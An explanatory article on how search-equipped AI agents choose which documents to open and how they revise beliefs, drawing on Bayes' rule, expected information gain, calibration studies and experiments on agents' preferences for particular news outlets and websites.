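# How AI agents choose which sources to consult and how they revise beliefs from them

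## What happens when an AI agent looks something up?

A search agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can issue queries, open documents and act on what it reads over several steps. A language model without search can draw only on its training and the user's message. Search adds text retrieved moments before the answer, and the agent's own choices partly determine which text that is. Understanding the answer therefore requires explaining how the agent came to read these documents and not others, and how much they changed its answer.

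When a person asks a question, the agent either answers at once or writes a query, a short string of search terms. A separate program runs the query against an index (a stored collection of pages) and sends back a results page, which typically gives each document's title, web address and a snippet of a few words. The agent can then open a document, which puts the full text into its context window, the stretch of text it works from when producing its next words. It can also search again in different words, open something else, or stop and write its answer. A document counts as surfaced once a results page lists it, but as opened only if the agent fetches the full text, so an agent can surface a document that would have corrected a mistake and never open it.

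Commercial products follow this pattern with variations. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, the model decides when to search, and the cycle can repeat many times within one request. A question about a single fact usually takes one to three searches, and comparative research can take ten or more. OpenAI lists separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding a passage within a page. Surfacing and opening are less distinct in some products. In the basic version of Claude's tool, the content of every result goes straight into the context window, while in newer versions the model writes code that filters the results first.

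Most agent search sessions are short. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions, of which 47.77% consisted of a single query. Of the rest, 90% ended within ten queries. Human searchers stopped sooner in the older web logs that Ning and colleagues use for comparison, where 77.6% of sessions had only one query. Because the DeepResearchGym logs contain neither the agents' instructions nor their final answers, they can't be used to judge whether the extra searching helped.

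### One logged search

An agent's steps are easier to follow one at a time when somebody knows the right answer and every document in the collection. Xiao and Yu (2026), of Amazon Web Services, create such cases in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* by generating small fictional worlds and letting agents search them. In one world, the agent has to find out who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. No such symposium exists, so no model can have memorised the answer.

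The world contains twenty documents, each a sentence or two long. Three name Ines Ashdown, the answer the researchers designated as correct, two name Maren Morrow, and the other fifteen are about something else. The agent in this run was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its instructions told it to use the search tool, think step by step, and finish with an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. It had a keyword search that returned up to three documents and a reader that opened one document at a time, and it could make three calls in total across the two tools.

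The agent used its first call to search for "Stellenbrook Symposium 2003 director" and got three results. The first was the symposium's bulletin, with a snippet that cut off just after giving the director's first name as Maren. The second was a document titled "Recollections of the Stellenbrook Symposium", whose snippet cut off after the name Ines. The third was a note on an unrelated person, Maren Marek. The results page therefore already showed part of the contradiction. The agent opened the bulletin and then the Recollections, which used up its remaining calls. It answered that the documents conflict, with one naming Morrow and the other Ashdown, and did not choose between them. Two language models from another company graded the answer, and the final grade was "no choice".

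The agent's decision not to choose is hard to fault, given that it had read one document on each side. The collection leaned three to two towards Ashdown, but the agent could only have discovered this by searching more, which its budget didn't allow. Because of that limit, the run also doesn't show when Haiku 4.5 would have stopped on its own. Nor does the outcome generalise to other models. Across the trials of this type, Haiku 4.5 declined to choose 64% of the time, GLM-5 (from the Chinese company Z.AI) 89% of the time, and Anthropic's larger Opus 5 only 3% of the time.

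### Who chooses what

An agent with full freedom decides whether to search, how to word the query, what to open, and when to stop. In the Stellenbrook run, the agent made only some of these decisions. It searched, chose the four words of the query, passed over Maren Marek, and opened the two relevant documents in the order the page listed them, but its budget determined when it stopped.

Xiao and Yu wrote the documents, built the index, and capped the results page at three entries. They also fixed which documents would appear on the first page and in what order. In a matched run, they put the Recollections first, which let them test whether position alone changes the answer. These choices affect what an agent reads, since it cannot open a document missing from the index and is unlikely to open one ranked low.

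Developers have much the same control outside the laboratory. Those who build on Claude can cap the number of searches, allow or block particular sites, set the user's location, and write standing instructions that make the model more or less likely to search. OpenAI lets developers list up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains, restrict the search tool to stored copies of pages, and adjust how much of the result text reaches the model. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore read quite different pages for the same question. If an agent repeatedly cites one newspaper, the cause may be the model, the search ranking, or a developer's list of allowed sites.

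Some choices that appear to be the agent's are fixed settings. DeepResearchGym lets an agent request between 1 and 100 documents per query. Ning and colleagues found that over 90% of sessions used 1, 5 or 10, and that only 1.35% changed the number partway through, which suggests that developers set the number in the program. In some products that search the web, the agent decides very little. Microsoft's simplest mode sends the user's own words directly to the search tool and answers from the top-ranked sources, without planning. One of OpenAI's older interfaces searches before every reply, even when the question doesn't need it. The sources used by systems like these aren't good evidence of which sources a model would choose.

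Finally, the user may supply the material. Someone who attaches a report and asks for a summary has already chosen the source for the agent.

### What counts as a belief

Philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything in the way people do. Experiments on search agents can leave the question open because they define belief by what an observer can record, which implies nothing about inner experience. The record can be a stated answer (Ashdown or Morrow), a rating from 0 to 100, a probability, or an action. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use three of these in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They ask a model to pick between a supporting and an opposing statement and to rate its agreement, with 50 as neutral. They also give it a task with a set of tools, where each choice of tool implies a stance, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies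 something about veganism. They measure again after the model reads or discusses something. The belief shift is the change between the two measurements.

These measures can give different results. A rating can fall from 80 to 55 without any change in the stated answer. A rating of agreement also isn't a probability, since someone can be nearly certain that a tax would cut emissions and still agree only weakly that a government should adopt it. Actions depend on stakes as well as beliefs, which is why a doctor orders a test for a disease that the patient probably doesn't have. Geng and colleagues add that task demands and safety constraints affect what a model does. After GPT-5 researched political figures and their writings on the web, its stated position changed on 1.7% of the political questions in their study, while its actions changed sides on 9.9%. Part of that gap may be noise, since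 a language model had to judge which side each action took. Still, someone who looked only at the stated answers would have concluded that the research had almost no effect on GPT-5.

"The model's probability" can refer to different numbers. It can be a figure the model writes, such as "70%", or the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer as it produced them, which an experimenter can look up. Earlier studies differ on which number better matches how often the model is right. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the result can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) cautions that such signals need not directly measure one underlying belief.

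*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models' actions disagree with what they say. The researchers asked a model for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. They asked what to do about the same patient in a separate context, so that neither reply could influence the other. Then they checked whether the action helped predict the true diagnosis once the stated probability was known. If it did, the decision drew on information that the stated probability left out. They found such information, though only a little in the strongest models.

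Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reach a similar result with a different method. They gave each model 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then tried to predict one kind of response from the other using a single hidden number per case. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked responses correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. As an example of incoherence, they describe a model that gives an event a 60% probability and then refuses a bet on it at 2 to 1. If the bet pays a profit of two dollars for each dollar staked, accepting it would earn an average of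 80 cents per dollar.

This gives some support to measuring strong models' beliefs by asking them for a probability. But both studies gave models fixed cases. Neither tested whether a model's stated probability and its action change together after it has done its own search, so an experiment on search agents would do better to record more than one measure of belief.

### How far a document should move an answer

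A shift is hard to interpret without some idea of how large it ought to be. The standard yardstick is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Call the agent's probability before it reads the evidence its prior. Then:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how likely it is if the claim is false)

Suppose the agent's prior for a claim is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. It then reads something three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The agent has taken full account of the evidence, but the claim is still more likely false than true. An experimenter who recorded only a yes or no answer would see no change.

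The size of the shift in percentage points also depends on the starting point. The same document takes a prior of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to about 96% (odds of 27 to 1). This is a rise of only 6 points, compared with 23 for the other agent, but both agents' odds tripled, so the smaller rise doesn't mean that this agent is more stubborn.

The rule also makes sense of the Stellenbrook run. Suppose the agent begins undecided between the two names and treats each document as three times as likely to exist if the person it names was the director as if the other person was. The bulletin moves the odds to 3 to 1 for Morrow, and the Recollections bring them back to even. Declining to choose is a reasonable way to report even odds. The number three is arbitrary, though. Documents don't come with such a number, and estimating it is much of the difficulty of judging sources.

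### Evidence the agent chose and evidence it received

Documents are self-selected evidence when an agent reads them because of its own queries and choices, and imposed evidence when someone else places them in its context. Self-selection is never complete, because the agent can only choose from what the search index and ranking offer. Many sessions mix the two kinds of evidence, as when a user attaches a report and asks the agent to check it against the web.

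When an agent searches freely and its answer changes, the final answer alone doesn't show whether the agent read too selectively or weighed what it read badly. Suppose an agent begins undecided about Stellenbrook and finishes 75% confident in Maren Morrow, or odds of 3 to 1. It may have opened only the bulletin, updated correctly using a weight of three, and stopped. Or it may have opened both documents, given the bulletin a weight of three, and wrongly given the Recollections no weight. Telling the agent to open more sources might fix the first problem but not the second.

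Researchers can tell these two apart using a log of opened documents. This is harder in longer searches, because how an agent weighs documents at one step affects which ones it chooses at the next. An agent that finds the bulletin persuasive may put Morrow's name into its next query and so find more documents about Morrow. Ning and colleagues found that, on average, 54% of the new words in an agent's follow-up queries had appeared in results it had already received. This overlap is what one would expect if what agents read influences what they search for, but it doesn't prove that the results caused the wording, since some of those words would have come up anyway.

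Comparing an agent that searches freely with one that is given documents also doesn't show the effect of choosing sources, unless both read the same documents. Xiao and Yu also ran their questions without any tools and pasted all five relevant documents into the prompt in full. The order of the documents affected answers far more in the search version. But an agent with three tool calls could open at most two documents, so the two versions differed in what the agent read as well as in who chose it. Geng and colleagues face a similar problem because their models read supplied texts of up to 80,000 words, while their research agents mostly gathered short excerpts and summaries. To isolate the effect of choosing, an experimenter would have to give one copy of an agent the same documents, in the same order, that another copy had chosen. This design is called yoked replay.

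## What would sound choice of sources and sound revision look like?

Bayes' rule covers what an agent should believe after it has read a document. To choose a document, the agent has to judge how useful it will be before seeing its contents. The standard approach is to list the possible results of a lookup, work out what the agent should believe after each one, and average how useful the results would be, weighted by their probability.

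### The value of a search before it runs

The calculation starts with a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. For a claim to which the agent gives probability p:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The unit is the bit. Uncertainty is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, 0.88 bits at 70%, 0.29 bits at 95%, and zero when the agent is certain either way. The expected information gain (EIG) of a lookup x is the agent's current uncertainty minus the uncertainty it expects to have left afterwards:

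EIG(x) = H(p) − Σ P(y) × H(p_y)

In this formula, y is a possible result, P(y) is the agent's probability of that result, and p_y is the probability it would give the claim after seeing it. Σ means a sum over all possible results. If two lookups use the same resources, the agent learns more on average from the one with the higher EIG. EIG is zero for a page whose contents the agent can already predict, even an authoritative one, and for a surprising page that has no bearing on the claim.

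The same quantities obey a second rule, which is that the average of the possible posteriors (the probabilities after reading) must equal the prior:

Σ P(y) × p_y = p

This holds because P(y) × p_y is the chance that the result is y and the claim is true. Adding those chances over every result gives the chance that the claim is true.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a shop opens on Sundays and is about to check the shop's website, which it trusts completely. By the agent's own estimate, there is a 90% chance that its probability will rise by 10 points and a 10% chance that it will fall by 90 points, so the expected change is zero. An agent can therefore think that a search will probably support its view, but it can't expect the search to raise its probability on average. If it did, it should raise the probability now, without waiting for the search.

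Experimenters can use this rule as a check. If an agent's probabilities for the answers it first favoured rise on average over many questions, then either they started too low or the agent is interpreting the evidence too favourably. The check works only for a fixed claim. An agent's confidence in its final answer should rise as it searches, because it can switch answers. In the shop example, that confidence rises from 90% to 100% whichever answer the website confirms.

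### When a like-minded source is the better choice

Consulting only sources that share your views can be the right choice, even though it looks like bad judgement. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to buy a laptop, thinks there is a 70% chance that it's a good one, and has time to consult one reviewer. Reviewer P recommends every good laptop but also half of the bad ones. Reviewer C rejects every bad laptop but also half of the good ones. P therefore leans towards what the agent already thinks, and C leans against it.

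| Reply | Chance of getting it | Probability that the laptop is good afterwards | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P recommends | 85% | 82% | Buy |
| P rejects | 15% | 0% | Don't buy |
| C recommends | 35% | 100% | Buy |
| C rejects | 65% | 54% | Buy |

Without advice, the agent would buy the laptop and be right 70% of the time. With P's advice, it still buys whenever the laptop is good and avoids half of the bad ones, so it is right 85% of the time. C's advice never changes the decision, because the laptop is more likely good than bad even after C rejects it. The agent is therefore still right only 70% of the time.

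The result depends on the reviewers' error rates. If C rejected fewer than about 21% of good laptops, the agent would make fewer mistakes by following C than by following P.

The best choice of source also depends on the stakes. C's reply carries some information (its EIG is 0.23 bits, against 0.31 for P), and a more cautious buyer could use it. If buying a good laptop gains 1 and buying a bad one loses 4, the agent should buy only when it is more than 80% sure the laptop is good. Following P gains 0.70 on average from good laptops and loses 0.60 on bad ones, for a net gain of 0.10. C recommends laptops less often but never recommends a bad one, so following C gains 0.35. An agent that maximised EIG would therefore choose P, the worse reviewer for this buyer.

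Consulting P also makes sense only if the agent changes its mind when P disagrees with it. P never rejects a good laptop, so any laptop P rejects is bad. An agent that consults a like-minded source but ignores its rare disagreements is back to being right 70% of the time.

Two agents can come to disagree more even when both choose their sources soundly. A second agent that gives the laptop only a 30% chance of being good would, by the same reasoning, consult C. If the laptop is bad, C rejects it and the second agent's estimate drops to about 18%. In half of such cases, P recommends the laptop and the first agent's estimate rises to 82%. The agents then disagree more than before, although neither has made a mistake. Growing disagreement between people who read different sources is therefore weak evidence that any of them is reasoning badly.

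Economists have offered other explanations for selective exposure, the tendency to consult sources one already agrees with. In 2005, Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer considered readers who prefer news that fits their beliefs. A year later, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro considered readers who don't know how reliable an outlet is and trust it less when it contradicts their beliefs. The laptop example needs neither assumption. Its agent only wants to be right, knows exactly how often each reviewer errs, and is short of time.

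A 2017 laboratory experiment tested whether people choose sources this way. The researchers asked 201 Americans to guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn in which either 60% or 80% of the balls were blue. Before guessing, each participant had to consult either a Blue Expert or a Red Expert. Some Blue Experts knew the colour and reported it truthfully, while the uninformed ones always said blue. Red Experts did the same, except that the uninformed ones always said red. Participants knew what share of each group was uninformed, and they earned a dollar if they guessed correctly in one randomly chosen round out of five.

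When half of each group was uninformed, participants chose the Blue Expert 66% of the time with the 60% urn and 70% of the time with the 80% urn. This was the better choice in both cases, for the same reason that P beats C.

The researchers then made the Red Experts more reliable, with only 30% uninformed compared with 70% of the Blue Experts. This made the Red Expert the better choice for the 60% urn, but the Blue Expert was still better for the 80% urn. There, consulting the Blue Expert would give 86% correct guesses, while consulting the Red Expert could give no more than the 80% achieved by always guessing blue. But participants chose the Blue Expert only 24% of the time with each urn. They seem to have followed the rule "ask the more reliable expert" and ignored how strongly the urn already favoured blue. With the 80% urn, they guessed less accurately than if they had ignored the experts.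 Part of the loss came from misusing the advice, since many participants didn't change their guess even when a Blue Expert said red, which only an informed one would do.

The experiment shows that favouring the more reliable source can be a mistake. It can't show how the same people choose their news, because coloured balls don't engage their loyalties. The finding also matters for judging search agents, because to tell whether an agent chose well, one needs to know what it believed beforehand and what it was trying to decide, as well as which sites it visited.

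### Why it matters how the evidence was selected

The laptop buyer knew how each reviewer worked, but an agent reading documents also has to consider how those documents reached it. Suppose ten studies have tested whether a treatment works. Six suggest that it does and four that it doesn't, and each study is 1.5 times as likely to be right as wrong. An agent that starts from even odds and reads all ten should multiply its odds by 1.5 six times and divide by 1.5 four times, which gives 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69%. If the agent sees only the six favourable studies and assumes there are no others, it gets 11.4 to 1, or 92%.

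Even if all six studies are free of errors, the agent makes a mistake if it updates on "these six studies were favourable" instead of "someone showed me these six favourable studies". How far it should update depends on who showed it the studies and how they were chosen. If the manufacturer supplies six favourable studies whenever at least six of the ten came out that way, the agent learns only that at least six were favourable. This has a 63% chance of happening if the treatment works and a 17% chance if it doesn't, so the agent should end up at 79%. If the manufacturer had a hundred studies to pick from, it could find six favourable ones whether or not the treatment works, and the agent should stay at 50%. The same six studies can thus justify 92%, 79% or no change, which is why experimenters can mislead agents using only true statements.

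An agent can also do the selecting itself, for instance by testing only the hypothesis it favours or opening only the results with encouraging titles. It can avoid this problem without opening every result. If a results page lists ten studies and the snippets show that four were negative, those four snippets are evidence even if the agent never opens the studies. An agent that reads studies in random order and stops once it feels sure enough can still arrive at the right probability, provided it counts every study it has read. Its beliefs can become skewed when a document's chance of reaching it depends on which conclusion the document supports, and the agent doesn't account for this when it updates.

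When three websites carry the same news agency report, an agent that reads all three has found only one piece of evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the weight of the second page depends on how much more likely it was to appear if the report is true than if it is false, given that the first page exists. If the second site reprints everything the agency sends, the page was equally likely to appear either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. If the site's editors checked the story and would have dropped a false one, the second page adds something, though less than an independent report would.

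Counting copies separately can reverse an answer. In the Stellenbrook example, three documents support Ashdown and two support Morrow. If each document has a weight of three, an agent that starts undecided and reads all five should give Ashdown odds of 27 to 9, or 75%. But if two of the Ashdown documents only repeat the third, Ashdown has one independent document against Morrow's two, and its odds fall to 3 to 9, or 25%.

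### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, as of June 2026, Anthropic asks for calibrated uncertainty. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. Anthropic wants Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies. It also wants Claude to express no more or less confidence than it has.

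Anthropic asks Claude to use judgement about sources. Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. If a search result contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information and not as commands. The constitution also rules out creating false impressions through selective emphasis. An answer that told the user about the six favourable studies and left out the other four would break that rule.

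OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 edition, the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors include expressing uncertainty, trying to avoid factual and reasoning errors, and giving users what they need to make informed decisions (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, that edition also clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. An edition of 18 August 2026 clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

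"Authority" here concerns instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a Chain of Command for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Whether a model should follow an instruction it finds on a web page is a separate question from whether it should believe the page's factual claims.

These documents set out aims, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always meet them. Calibration is the easiest aim to check, because anyone with a set of questions and answers can compare a model's stated probabilities with how often it is right. Scepticism towards unreliable websites is harder to score, and it doesn't protect an agent from being misled by a one-sided selection of sound studies.

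### Can models tell which evidence would be compelling?

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) used real results from biology to measure both models' calibration and their choice of evidence. Most of the researchers work at the company Edison Scientific. They assembled 96,000 hypotheses from published data in three areas: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells depend on, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain cell line.

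For each hypothesis, the researchers held back the experiment that had tested it directly. They showed the model up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some barely relevant, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. To see how models revise, they also asked for a probability at every stage, from no evidence to all 16 results, for a smaller set of hypotheses. They scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses were true, and a forecaster who said 50% every time would score 0.25.

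Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did statistically no better than that. But given one true and one false hypothesis, Opus 5 would give the true one the higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. They did poorly because their probabilities were generally too low. This is partly excusable, because the researchers had artificially balanced the number of true and false hypotheses, and it is reasonable to expect most such hypotheses to fail. But telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly, and it made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

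Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the task. After each forecast, the model received a reward of 1 minus the squared error, so a forecast of 80% earned 0.96 if the hypothesis was true and 0.36 if it was false. Under this rule, a model earns the most on average by stating the probability it actually assigns. One version of the trained models, called Ibis0, states a probability immediately, and another reasons first. A third, trained with a similar rule, outputs a number from an added layer without writing any text. The third version forecast best, with a Brier score of 0.177, and ranked pairs correctly 82% of the time. The versions that write out their probabilities were better calibrated. Reasoning first gave no advantage after training.

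The study also tested whether each revision was the right size. If a new result leads a model to double its odds on a hypothesis, hypotheses in that position should turn out true at double the odds too. Igoe and colleagues summarised this in a slope, where 1 means that revisions are the right size on average and anything lower means that they are too large. Every model fell below 1. Untrained Qwen3, when it answered immediately, had a slope of 0.13, so its revisions were about eight times too large in log odds. The Ibis0 version that answers immediately reached 0.89, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell in between. The numerical version made the best forecasts but reached only 0.41, which shows that a model can arrive at good probabilities and still overreact to individual pieces of evidence.

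Models also differed from expert biologists in which results they treated as relevant. In the drug data, all of them underweighted results from a different drug that works by the same mechanism. All except Ibis0 overweighted genome-wide summaries, which bear only indirectly on a single gene.

To test how models choose evidence, the researchers hid the outcomes of 16 experiments and let a model reveal them one at a time. Some models picked the experiment they thought best. The alternative was to calculate EIG, much as in the laptop table. Ibis0 estimated how likely each experiment was to come out positive. A second model, trained to imitate experimental results, then wrote one positive and one negative outcome for each experiment, and Ibis0 gave its revised probability after each outcome. The program chose the experiment expected to leave the least uncertainty.

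The first experiment chosen this way reduced uncertainty by an average of 0.155 bits, compared with 0.062 bits for the best model that picked directly and 0.023 bits for random choice. Training did not improve Ibis0's direct picks, so in this task good probabilities helped only when a program used them to calculate expected information gain (EIG).

Igoe and colleagues describe this as 2.5 times the efficiency of the best frontier model, which overstates the practical benefit. They measured the drop in uncertainty with a version of Ibis0, which is from the same family as the model making the choices. A drop in uncertainty can also mean that a model has become more confident in a wrong answer. When they instead measured the probability given to the correct answer, the EIG method needed 30 to 40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly ahead of Opus 5. In the drug data, the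 EIG method and Opus 5 were tied even on information gained.

It is also unclear how far the training carries over to new subjects. When the researchers trained the numerical version on two areas and tested it on the third, it stayed calibrated but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. The task was also tidier than a web search, with short summaries in a fixed format and a closed list of experiments that all had the same cost. Igoe and colleagues suggest using their method to test how models respond to conflicts of interest, institutional affiliations and missing detail. Search agents face these constantly, and often have little more than a title and a web address when deciding what to open.

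## Do agents favour some sites and publishers, and why?

An agent has a source preference if it favours items from one site or publisher over equally good items from another. Citation counts alone can't establish such a preference, because a frequently cited site may publish more or have better material. Experimenters therefore either keep an item's text fixed and change its source label (the name or web address that tells the agent where it comes from), or compare items that meet a user's needs equally well.

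### The same text under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) took the first approach with twelve language models from six developers. The researchers gave each model two items with the same meaning, attributed them to different sources, and asked which was better. For news, the items were short articles written by a language model about the same event, such as a concert cut short by rain, and the question was which showed higher journalistic standards. Similar tests used research papers labelled with journals and conferences, and products labelled with online shops. The researchers paired each source with every other source equally often and controlled for the order of the items. A model that judged only by content would have chosen each source about half the time.

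Several models chose some sources much more or less than half the time. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences mostly ranked the sources similarly, perhaps because they were trained on many of the same web pages. Later training also matters, since two models built on the same Llama base but trained differently afterwards had markedly different preferences.

All twelve models, even the larger ones, are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The biggest model of known size had 14.7 billion parameters, and the two from OpenAI were GPT-4.1 mini and nano. The models also did no searching, because the researchers gave them the items. The study shows that a label can sway a model's choice, but it is weaker evidence about how current search agents behave.

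Khan and colleagues also asked the models directly which sources they considered better. The answers were often a poor guide to which labelled items the models chose. How well the two matched varied widely by model and type of source, and the direct answers tended to be more extreme. In a version that replaced outlets' names with follower counts, GPT-4.1 mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but leaned towards those with more followers when it chose between articles.

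The preferences also depended on the topic, often sensibly. Models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but 19% when it was computer vision. They chose Best Buy, an American electronics chain, 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the label gave its name, but only 53% when the label gave its X handle, @apfactcheck. The model apparently didn't recognise that both referred to the same organisation, which suggests that an impostor with a convincing name could do better than the real organisation under an unfamiliar one. Models also treated a source differently depending on whether the label gave the year it was established or its equivalent age in years.

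Khan and colleagues then tested models on real news using AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of American news outlets and groups their coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose one of three articles, which came from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Many models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the labels than when the researchers hid them. When the researchers swapped the labels, the choices largely followed the names, so right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. The smallest models showed little of this pattern.

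An instruction not to favour any particular source made little difference, and sometimes strengthened the lean towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. To look for an explanation, the researchers counted how often each outlet's name appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of text used to train language models. The counts didn't match the rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase more often than CNN or the BBC, yet it ranked low and they ranked high.

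### Political slant in citations

In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured how large this kind of slant is when a model writes an answer and cites a source. They wrote 1,340 questions about events of 2024 with the help of a language model. For each question, they gave five models a passage from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and told them to cite exactly one. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, one of Meta's Llama models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. None was told to take a political side. In a sample of 50 questions, human raters found the two passages equally relevant 94% of the time.

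All five models leaned modestly left in their citations, with slant scores between 5 and 11. The slant score is the number of left-leaning citations minus the number of right-leaning ones, as a percentage of the total. A score of 10 means 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones.

Averaged over the five models, the score was 7.7 with the true outlet names, 2.8 with no names, and −1.8 with the names swapped. If names and text contribute separately, swapping the names reverses only the names' contribution, so the names account for about 4.7 points of the original slant and the text for about 2.9. The names thus mattered more than the text, as the paper's title claims. But Dai and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that swapping the names almost fully reverses the slant. A full reversal would have produced −7.7, and GPT-4o still leaned left after the swap.

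The wording of the question mattered more than either. When Dai and colleagues repeated the test with questions based on only one of the two passages, scores ranged from 15 to 28 for the left-leaning passage and from −7 to −21 for the right-leaning one. For questions based on the right-leaning passage, swapping the names also pushed two of the five models in the opposite direction to what the researchers' account predicts.

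The models could recognise an outlet's politics far more easily than an article's. GPT-4o correctly classified 64% of articles as left- or right-leaning from the text alone, and 99.8% from the outlet's name alone. Conventional search-ranking programs, which score passages by how well they match the question, showed a slant within about 3 points of zero with or without the names. This suggests that the slant in this experiment came from the language model, though a commercial product's search index could add its own.

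According to *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN, and rarely cited right-leaning outlets. The pattern was less clear for Google's Gemini. Citation counts like these can't distinguish a preference for certain outlets from differences in what the outlets had published on the question.

### Measuring preference in a real search

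On a real results page, the shops, hotel sites and journals all offer different items. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure preference despite these differences. They tested twelve models, some recent (such as GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash) and some old (such as Llama 3.1 8B), on 4,822 requests. Of these, 1,500 were for products, 786 for hotels and other accommodation, and 2,536 for research papers.

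The agent wrote its own query and received up to ten results from the live web. It could select as many as it thought worth showing the user, or search again, with a limit of three searches. It couldn't open any page, so its only evidence was the titles, snippets and web addresses.

To find equally good items, Song and colleagues had another language model check every result against each of the user's requirements, such as "machine washable" or "under $50". They gave the model each result's title and snippet, with the site's name and address removed. Its decisions matched those of human annotators 85 to 89% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Two results from different sites counted as a matched pair if they met exactly the same requirements.

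Position also affects what agents choose, so the researchers showed each list several times, rotating it until every item had appeared in every position. They could then compare two items in the same position, for example by checking whether the agent selected item A when A was third and item B when B was third. If the agent selected both or neither, it treated them alike; otherwise, it selected only A or only B.

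Averaging these outcomes for each site would be misleading, because sites face different competition. A shop that mostly appears next to YouTube videos would look more popular than one that mostly appears next to Walmart. Song and colleagues therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, which rates competitors from the results of paired contests and allows for the strength of their opponents, much as chess ratings do. They used a version that allows ties. If the two sites have ratings a and b, the probabilities of the three outcomes are in proportion to these weights:

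only A selected: e^a

only B selected: e^b

tie: ν × e^((a + b)/2)

The number ν (the Greek letter nu) controls how common ties are. The researchers set the average rating to zero, and defined a site's preference score as how much more often the agent would select its item than an equally suitable one from an average site. For a site with rating β, this is:

score = (e^β − 1) ÷ (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))

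If a site has a rating of 0.5 and ν is 1, the weights are 1.65 for the site, 1 for the average site and 1.28 for a tie, which add up to 3.93. The agent therefore selects only this site's item 41.9% of the time, only the average site's item 25.4% of the time, and treats them alike 32.6% of the time. The score is the difference between the first two percentages, about 16 percentage points.

Song and colleagues called a site preferred or dispreferred if its rating differed from zero by more than chance would explain, and neutral otherwise. Most of the sites they rated were neutral, but the agent wasn't necessarily indifferent to them, since many sites appeared too rarely to give a clear result.

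### Which sites the agents favoured

Every model preferred some sites and avoided others in all three domains. For the four most frequent sites in each domain, 110 of the 144 model-site combinations showed a clear preference for or against the site. The median score was +15 points for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. For papers, the repository arXiv scored between +16 and +34. For hotels, Booking.com scored between +6 and +21, and Facebook between −19 and −52.

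The models largely agreed with each other. They had opposite preferences on only two of these twelve sites, Amazon and eBay, which GPT-5.4 nano avoided and several others preferred. The kind of business doesn't fully explain the pattern, since all twelve models preferred Walmart but only two preferred Target, a similar chain. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences, so the problem isn't obviously going away as models improve.

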